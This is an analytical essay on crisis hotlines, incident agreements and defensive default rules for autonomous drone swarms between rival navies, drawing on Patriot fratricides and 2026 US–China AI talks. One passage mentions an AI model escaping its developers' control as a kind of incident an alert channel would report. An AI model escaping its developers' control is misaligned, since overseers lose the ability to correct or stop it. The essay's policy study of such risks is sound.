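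Even perfect sensors can't tell an admiral what her rival intends. In March 1980, American sensors correctly detected four missiles that a Soviet submarine force had launched near the Kuril Islands as part of a training exercise. The apparent path of one was unusual enough to bring senior officers into a conference. A drone that lost its radio link and drifted across the strait would pose the same problem, because the camera and the radar would both correctly show it approaching. RSIS warns that AI can speed up detecting such movements much more easily than judging what they mean. The other admiral may already know that he has lost control of the drone, and a message from him could settle the question faster than another sensor could.

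## Can rival governments still communicate in time?

In a crisis, a government needs to be able to communicate with both its rival and its own weapons. Suppose an admiral's drone drifts across a strait. He can explain it in one message, but only if he can reach his rival and she believes him. He may also want to stop the rest of his swarm from moving, which requires a working link to those drones. A ceasefire offer means little if the government making it can't reach its own weapons, and if a commander halts a swarm without telling the other side, they may not recognize the restraint.

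### An order to stop

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that militaries make weapons autonomous partly so that the weapons can keep working without a link to their operators. But without that link, nobody can call them back. Two governments could agree to a ceasefire while their drones kept attacking, which might wreck the truce. Similarly, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. An unmanned ship that is out of contact could threaten a ceasefire for longer than a small drone could, because the ship can stay at sea for months while the drone's battery soon runs out.

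The communications link between an admiral and her swarm of autonomous weapons also has to carry reports back to her. If the swarm fires at a glint of sunlight, she can't tell her rival that it was a mistake until she knows that her side fired first, and why.

An order to stop is easier to protect from jamming than most other traffic because it is short. Suppose a transmitter sends a million bits of video a second. If it instead takes a whole second to send a 100-bit order, each bit carries 10,000 times as much energy, so a jammer that blocks the video may not block the order. A navy that can no longer steer its drones might therefore still be able to stop them, if they have suitable receivers.

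The drones must also verify that the order is genuine, or the rival could disarm the whole swarm with a forgery. One common method uses a secret key, which the sender combines with the message and the time to produce a short code. A drone with the same key repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. A rival who records the order can't replay it an hour later, because the time no longer fits. The rival might extract the key from a captured drone, so each drone should have its own. The owner must still decide in advance what a drone does when no order can reach it.

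### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles on Moscow radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a hotline between their leaders. According to CNAS, both accepted that war might come, but wanted it to start only by deliberate decision, not by accident or misunderstanding.

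The hotline carried typed messages rather than voices, which gave translators a fixed text and leaders some time to think. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying there. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft moving and might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

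The original cable for the Washington–Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. A Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links, which made it harder for a single accident to cut the connection. Crisis lines need separate routes, and warnings need independent sensors, so that they don't depend on a single component.

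A modern hotline would also have to withstand cyberattacks and forged messages. Software can now imitate a leader's voice, and a forged call that announces an attack or falsely promises to stop one could do more harm than a hotline that doesn't work. Written messages with codes like those for the drones would help, and both sides could exchange routine test messages to check that the equipment and keys still worked.

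Engineering can't stop a determined enemy from destroying a cable or satellite, so the two sides also need an understanding that neither will attack the hotline. Each side then has to know which cables and satellites carry it. The hotline should not use the satellites that guide a swarm, because a navy that attacked them to blind the swarm would also cut the hotline. Both governments have an interest in sparing it, since either may need it to end a fight it is losing.

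### From ships to swarms

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after negotiations that began in 1967. They agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their warships, to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and to consult regularly. The agreement let naval officers resolve many problems without involving their leaders. It did not end all confrontations, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

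In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* suggests related measures, including rules of the road for autonomous systems and areas they may not enter. The right-hand column below shows what such an agreement might require in the strait.

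| | Ships under the 1972 agreement | Swarms under a new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before a dangerous activity | Notice by radio, usually three to five days ahead | Notice of where a swarm will operate and what movements to expect |
| When the two sides meet | No aiming weapons at passing ships, and agreed signals | A minimum distance, and signals for a lost link or a halt |
| After an accident | Information through naval attachés | A message within minutes, followed by sensor records |
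| Regular review | An annual meeting | A meeting that also covers near misses and software faults |

The 1972 agreement set no minimum distance between ships. Crews could judge what was safe, and a collision usually took minutes to develop. Swarms have far less time, so they probably need a fixed distance.

CNAS also suggests marking autonomous systems to show how much freedom they have. A light or radio signal could tell the other side whether a drone needs human approval, but its owner could easily lie. A signal that a drone has lost contact with its operators seems more useful. Ships that can't manoeuvre properly already show two red lights at night to warn others to keep clear. A drifting drone could broadcast a similar warning, and the other side could check it against the drone's movements. If the drone turned towards a warship and sped up, that would contradict the warning.

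Such rules can limit a fight even when they fail to prevent it. Chinese and Indian troops fought along their disputed Himalayan border in 2020 despite agreements meant to avoid such clashes. But they generally did not use firearms, consistent with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably reduced the death toll. Two navies might similarly fail to prevent a clash between their swarms but still refrain from firing missiles.

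### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a secure line between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

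China cancelled talks between military commanders and meetings on maritime safety after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. A year earlier, Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for the region, had complained that American calls on an existing hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Regular military talks began to resume only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

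Better equipment would not have made the Chinese minister answer the call. His government may have wanted to show anger, or officials may have had no instructions on what to say. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that reliable crisis lines would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. They have a point, because an admiral who expects to resolve a mistaken shot with an apology has less to lose by firing. But the same line could convince her that no attack is coming, which gives her less reason to fire.

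When China declined a Pentagon call about its balloon in February 2023, the balloon had already drifted for days and been shot down. Chinese leaders might answer more quickly if a fight threatened to spread. But an American admiral would be unwise to rely on this, and being able to call won't make her more willing to wait if she expects nobody to answer.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis begins. Routine contact gives officers names, procedures and some idea of how their counterparts normally behave. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit whose CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system. Such a system would help if bombs or hackers disabled the ordinary lines, but not if a government told its officials to stay silent.

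### The channel announced in 2026

China and the United States talked about AI more often in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

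*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue gets under way"). By early December there was no clear public report of whether the meeting had taken place.

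The US-China channel for alerts about AI incidents does not yet seem very useful for a military crisis. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the September round of talks, also handle trade. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

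Bessent apparently had in mind incidents involving either country's AI models, such as a model escaping its developers' control. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), warn that neither country's leading AI companies currently supply the information such a channel would need. They note that no American federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. This reporting gap matters less for drones in the strait, because a navy can order its own officers to report a mistaken shot. But the officers still need a fast way to send that report to the other navy.

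Military talks are closer to what the two admirals need. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and one in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. In September the American commander in the Pacific also met the Chinese general whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements inside the American government had slowed it. A short section on unmanned craft in that memorandum might do more to make the strait safer than the AI channel, because the people who would carry it out already command ships and aircraft there.

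Bessent also said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even if both sides keep to the reported agreement, a swarm that returns fire may not count as a major operation.

### What a call can stop

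A call between capitals takes minutes at best, so no hotline can interrupt two swarms that are already firing at each other. But talking beforehand can make such a clash less likely. CNAS suggests that a military sending an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could use a direct channel to explain how the vehicle will behave and answer the other side's questions. If an admiral knows that her rival's swarm will change formation at noon, she can tell her staff not to treat the movement as an attack. She should still track the swarm on radar, since the notice could be cover for a real attack.

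Calls are more useful after the first exchange of fire, when the next step may be an attack on ships or the far shore. In an example with invented times, the admiral needs 2 minutes to discover that her software fired first. Informing her government and agreeing on a message takes 10 more, reaching the other capital 5, and getting new orders to her rival another 10, so he hears from his own government after 27 minutes. If he plans to fire his coastal missiles after 15, the explanation arrives too late. A direct call between the two admirals, placed a minute after she learns what happened, would reach him by the 3-minute mark.

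A direct line saves this time only if both governments let their officers use it freely. Few governments would want an admiral to admit fault to an enemy without asking first. The two governments could agree in advance on a short message, such as "we are checking a possible malfunction and holding fire", that commits neither side to an explanation. Their capitals can exchange a full account later.

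The weapons' software could also send messages automatically. If it drops a false track one second after firing, it could turn the drone away and broadcast a coded signal that the shot was a mistake. The drone needs 10 seconds to cross 300 metres, so the other side's radar would have time to detect the turn. The rival's software would still have to delay its counter-attack for a second or two, and an attacker could exploit that pause by firing 50 drones and sending the same signal. Under a sensible rule, the rival's software would accept the signal for only one shot, and only if the drone visibly turned away. Engineers on both sides would also have to agree on the code and test it together, which requires more cooperation than most rivals manage.

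After a first exchange launched by software, rival admirals have time to talk only if heavier weapons, such as coastal batteries, still need human approval. If both sides let software launch the second exchange as well, lines of communication between them won't help.

### Why believe that it was an accident?

Horowitz and Scharre note that states have always struggled to tell whether an enemy soldier acted on orders. An autonomous weapon adds the possibility that it did something no person on its own side intended. That possibility could make a government's claim of an accident easier to believe, but it also gives an attacker an excuse.

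In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan complained that India had not promptly used the two countries' military hotline to warn it. Two days later, India said publicly that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. It had good reasons to accept that nobody had meant to start a war, since India had fired one missile without a warhead at a time of relative calm and nothing followed it. Iranian leaders had much less reason to believe the American account of the Vincennes, which had shot down an airliner during a period of fighting in the Gulf.

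The size of the attack is therefore useful evidence of intent. Suppose the admiral's rival thinks there is a 50% chance that she means to attack, and then one of her drones fires a single shot. If 80% of software mistakes would produce a single shot but only 5% of deliberate attacks would begin that way, the chance that she means to attack falls to 6%. But an attacker might begin with a single shot to make the attack look like a mistake. If 40% of deliberate attacks would begin that way, the chance falls only to 33%.

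The admiral's explanation could also frighten him, because to say that her software fired by mistake, she has to reveal that it can fire without approval. With the losses in the payoff table, learning this lowers his critical risk from 57% to 31%. If he puts the risk at 33%, it is now above the critical level, so he might fire because she told him the truth.

She can reduce this danger by pulling her drones back several kilometres, which she can begin at once and he can watch on radar. She should also send him the sensor data, but his staff will need time to study it and may suspect that she has altered it.

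An admiral may not need to fully convince her rival that an incident was an accident. If he wants to avoid a war, a plausible accident gives him a reason for restraint that he can explain to his government and the public. Restraint is easier for him if she admits the mistake quickly, before anyone has publicly promised revenge.

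## Should autonomous weapons default to defensive action?

Even a well-protected order may fail to reach a swarm, so a navy must decide beforehand what its drones will do on their own. One option is a defensive default. If a warning is ambiguous or the command link fails, a drone is allowed to protect itself and intercept munitions flying at it or at the ship it guards. It needs a person's order to attack the launcher, a crewed ship or aircraft, or the rival's territory.

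A defensive default governs only what a weapon does without new orders. A commander can still order an attack, so the default doesn't protect a rival state from a deliberate one. It offers some protection against attacks caused by software errors, and the rival may be less tempted to strike first if those errors are what it fears.

Altmann and Sauer report an argument from supporters of autonomous weapons that fits a defensive default well, which is that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A ship's crew may have to shoot to stay alive, whereas an admiral can let a drone take a hit. She will find that harder if many drones are under attack and the ship behind them has sailors aboard.

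### From pulling back to shooting back

The table ranks seven possible defaults by how alarming they would probably look, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, not an experimental result.

| Default | How it might look to the rival | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | A retreat, or a pause before a larger attack | Gives up the position |
| Hold position | Calm, or unaware of the danger | Drones are easy to hit |
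| Evade one object | A sudden move that could begin an attack | Breaks up the formation |
| Disperse | Preparation to attack from several sides | Drones are harder to control |
| Intercept | Self-defence, or an attack if he had fired nothing | Uses up interceptors |
| Jam | An attempt to blind him before an attack | May disrupt her own links |
| Return fire at the launcher | An attack | May start a longer exchange |

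Withdrawing gives both sides more time, but drones that guard a ship can't withdraw without exposing it. Jamming destroys nothing, yet it could alarm the rival state more than an interception would. An interceptor hits one object that has come close, while jamming can cut the rival off from its whole swarm. If the rival can't tell what its drones are doing, it may assume the worst.

Some automatic defences already return fire, and the military case for doing so is strong, because a launcher that survives can keep firing. But interceptors can give a person time to decide whether to fire back. Suppose a launcher fires one rocket every 5 seconds, and the admiral has 40 interceptors and uses two on each rocket. They will last about 100 seconds, which may be enough for an officer to order an attack on the launcher. If the rival fires 20 rockets at once, she has to use all 40 interceptors immediately,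 and they give her no extra time to decide.

An attack drone is both a munition and the craft that carries it, so the software needs a rule for when to treat one as incoming. If the swarms are a kilometre apart, it could treat a drone as incoming only after the drone has crossed the midpoint and kept approaching. At 30 metres a second, a drone at the midpoint is still nearly 17 seconds away. An interceptor that needs 4 seconds to reach it can wait more than 12 seconds before launching.

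### What automatic defences can do safely

Some defensive systems already intercept munitions without human approval. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives several examples. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, stop rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles in milliseconds. Other systems shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of detecting them by radar.

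A vehicle's defensive system has a short range and protects only that vehicle. A false alarm may waste a shot or hurt nearby soldiers, but it can't bring down an aircraft five kilometres up. Older systems also follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired. They may not be able to do this with software that has learned to recognise targets from examples.

The American Patriot air-defence system has a long range and shares the sky with friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes how its automatic mode came into use. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system that the Army built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded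 Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on the mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle every step.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, even a very rare error had millions of chances to occur. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

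### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should have answered automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard.

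Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause, according to the official inquiry, was that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as a hostile missile and engaged it under its self-defence rules. The American investigation similarly concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

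The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the factors that contributed to the accident. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. Patriot's software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

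The crew that shot down the Tornado was already following something close to a defensive default. A rule against attacking crewed aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had classified it as a missile. Narrower classification criteria might have saved it, and an interceptor with a shorter range would have, since the Tornado was flying at almost 18,000 feet.

The battery also lacked a full command link. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The proposed rule has a similar problem, because a drone that loses its link often also loses the information it needs to tell a threat from a friend. When the link fails, the software should therefore intercept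 only objects that would otherwise hit within seconds.

### Ready to fire

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing until someone made them ready. When electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, Hawley writes that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

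That accident is a warning to anyone who wants to separate preparation from attack. RSIS argues that armed forces need procedures that distinguish internal alerts and reversible readiness from visible movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Leaders often take precautions before they know what a warning means. A rival may see these precautions and respond, so that each side reacts to the other's caution. RSIS gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which governments could read as a political message or as preparation for war.

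In the strait, preparing interceptors would be reversible as long as this could never complete an order to fire. The F/A-18 shows that engineers have to build the separation between preparing and firing into the weapon, because a commander's intention to stop at readiness may not be enough.

A reversible step can also alarm the other side. In a third incident in 2003, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar. The battery had not fired at anyone and could have stopped tracking at once. If an admiral turns on her targeting radars as a precaution, her rival may feel as threatened as that pilot did. Search radars that are always on would give him less to react to.

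Holding fire is also risky. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission, so Hawley considers that the decision effectively stopped Patriot from doing its job. The Iraqis happened to fire no more missiles at the areas it defended. A default of holding fire would leave the admiral's ships just as exposed, with less reason to expect that the enemy would not fire.

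### Five seconds

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress. Defences that cannot wait that long would be exempt, and ARI distinguishes intercepting munitions already in flight from attacking people or platforms. It argues that people who have too little time merely approve what the machine recommends. A legal minimum would also make commanders justify removing the human decision rather than keeping it.

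Five seconds lies between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about 3 seconds could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding improved with more time up to about 7 seconds, after which extra time helped less. For the upper limit, ARI cites research on combat identification, in which delays of about 10 seconds in updating positions made identification much less effective.

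Neither kind of research fits the decision very well. A driver looks up at a familiar road, while an officer may have only a symbol on a screen and no way to see the object itself. The combat research concerns old information, but waiting 10 seconds while a radar continues to track an object brings in new information, which can make identification easier.

ARI also weakens its own case by arguing that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it. If that is true, ARI's 5-second minimum is too short. ARI accepts that operators also need training and well-designed displays, but its argument better supports a longer window.

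The Tornado is ARI's main example of a decision made too fast. ARI says that less than 10 seconds passed between detection and impact, citing Hawley's report, but the report contains no such figure. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the system classified it as a missile. The crew therefore probably had at least ten times the proposed minimum and still made the mistake.

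More time would probably have helped, since the inquiry thought the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew would have had to use that time to question the system, and the Army had not trained them to do that. The five-second rule might not have applied anyway, because the crew believed they were shooting at an incoming missile. ARI admits that the case does not prove a five-second delay would have prevented the accident.

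Giving a person the final decision does not prevent misidentification either. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, people mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

A five-second window could still let an officer catch an obvious error, such as a recommendation to attack a hospital ship. It would help much less if the officer had to approve 50 targets at once, since that leaves a tenth of a second for each. Congress would also need to decide whether an attack on an uncrewed drone counts as lethal. If it does not, the rule would not cover the fight most likely to start in the strait.

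The time available before launching interceptors depends on distance. At 300 metres, the software must launch within 6 seconds, which is too short for both a 2-second radar check and a 5-second decision by an officer. When the swarms are a kilometre apart and the midpoint is the line, there are 12 seconds, enough for both steps. An exemption that makes sense at close range might therefore be unnecessary at longer range.

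The Pentagon seems to be moving the other way, towards faster decisions. In June, a week after the president ordered a rapid update of the directive on autonomous weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the revision limited human judgement over the use of force. Gallego (2026) was concerned about American troops and allies, whom a weapon that fires too quickly could hit by mistake, as the Patriot missile system did.

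### What a rival could do with a known default

If drones always withdraw when they lose their link, a rival can clear them from the strait by jamming them, without firing a shot. If they hold position, he can jam them and then attack them while they are stationary. The admiral's rule reassures her rival because it is predictable, but that predictability also lets him exploit it. ARI makes the more general point that an enemy who can predict how machines will behave can also manipulate their behaviour.

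She can reduce this problem by announcing the limits of what her drones will do and keeping their tactics secret. She could tell her rival that they never cross the midpoint without an order, but not how many interceptors she has or which way the drones scatter. The drones could also hold position for a few minutes after losing the link before withdrawing, so he would have to keep jamming. A jammer gives away its position by transmitting, and an officer on a ship with working communications could decide what to do about it.

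A defensive default cannot make up for having too few interceptors. A rival could send cheap decoys across the midpoint until the admiral's interceptors ran out, then launch the real attack. He could also overwhelm her defences all at once, which Altmann and Sauer describe as a major aim of military research on swarms. If 100 drones attack and she has 60 interceptors that each succeed 80% of the time, 52 drones get through on average.

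The rule could even increase "use it or lose it" pressure. If the admiral knows that her swarm can't attack once it loses its link, she may want to order the attack before the jamming begins. Suppose a swarm that shuts down when jammed would add 30 to her loss from waiting. With the original losses in the payoff table, her critical risk falls from 57% to 40%. If the jammed swarm can still intercept, and this adds only 10 to her loss from waiting, the critical risk is 50%. A default that allows interception is therefore less dangerous than one that shuts the drones down, although she still has more reason to hurry than if nobody could jam her.

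### When a shield helps the attacker

Strong defences can make it safer to strike first. If a government attacks and destroys most of its enemy's weapons, its defences then need to stop only the few that remain. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence among the developments that threatened stability in the Cold War, and fear of accidental nuclear war contributed to the decision to limit it. They also mention that an American idea of using stealthy drones for missile defence reportedly alarmed Russia.

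Defences can make their owner quicker or slower to attack, depending on which attacks they can stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that the admiral's interceptors cope well with a weakened reply but not with a full first salvo. Her loss from starting a fight falls from 40 to 20 and her loss if both fire falls from 70 to 50, but her loss from waiting while he fires falls only from 100 to 95. Her critical risk drops from 57% to 31%, which makes her quicker to attack. If her interceptors are instead good enough to blunt the full salvo, those losses might be 30, 50 and 60, and her critical risk rises to 75%, which makes her slower to attack.

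A rule about what interceptors may shoot at does not remove this danger, because interceptors can obey the rule while protecting an admiral who has just ordered a surprise attack.

### Which weapons the rule would change

A defensive default works best for short-range interceptors that protect a ship or a group of drones and can't reach the other side. They reduce the gain from firing first if they can stop a first salvo, not just weaker retaliation from a force that has already been hit. For these weapons, the default mostly means leaving out automatic return fire, and the owner gives up little by accepting it.

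Drones that can either intercept or attack, like those in the strait, are a harder case. A defensive default makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it does not limit the damage the drones could do if the admiral ordered an attack. Suppose her rival faces an automated swarm and his critical risk, above which he would strike first, is 31%. He puts the chance of an attack at 35%, with 20 points for a deliberate attack and 15 for a software mistake. If he believes the default would prevent four out of five mistakes, his estimate falls to 23% and he holds fire. If he expects only a deliberate attack, the default does not change his estimate. He also has to believe the default is in force, which is difficult when he can't inspect the software. Interceptors without the range to cross the midpoint would convince him more than a promise not to cross it.

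A defensive default is least useful for long-range missiles and for drones that search for radars or launchers. These weapons have no defensive task, so the default can only make them hold, turn back or crash harmlessly. That would prevent some accidental attacks. But their owner would still gain as much from a surprise attack, and might order one sooner if the enemy is likely to jam their communications link. If such drones threaten a small nuclear power's few launchers, keeping the drones out of range would reassure its leaders more than any instruction in the drones' software.
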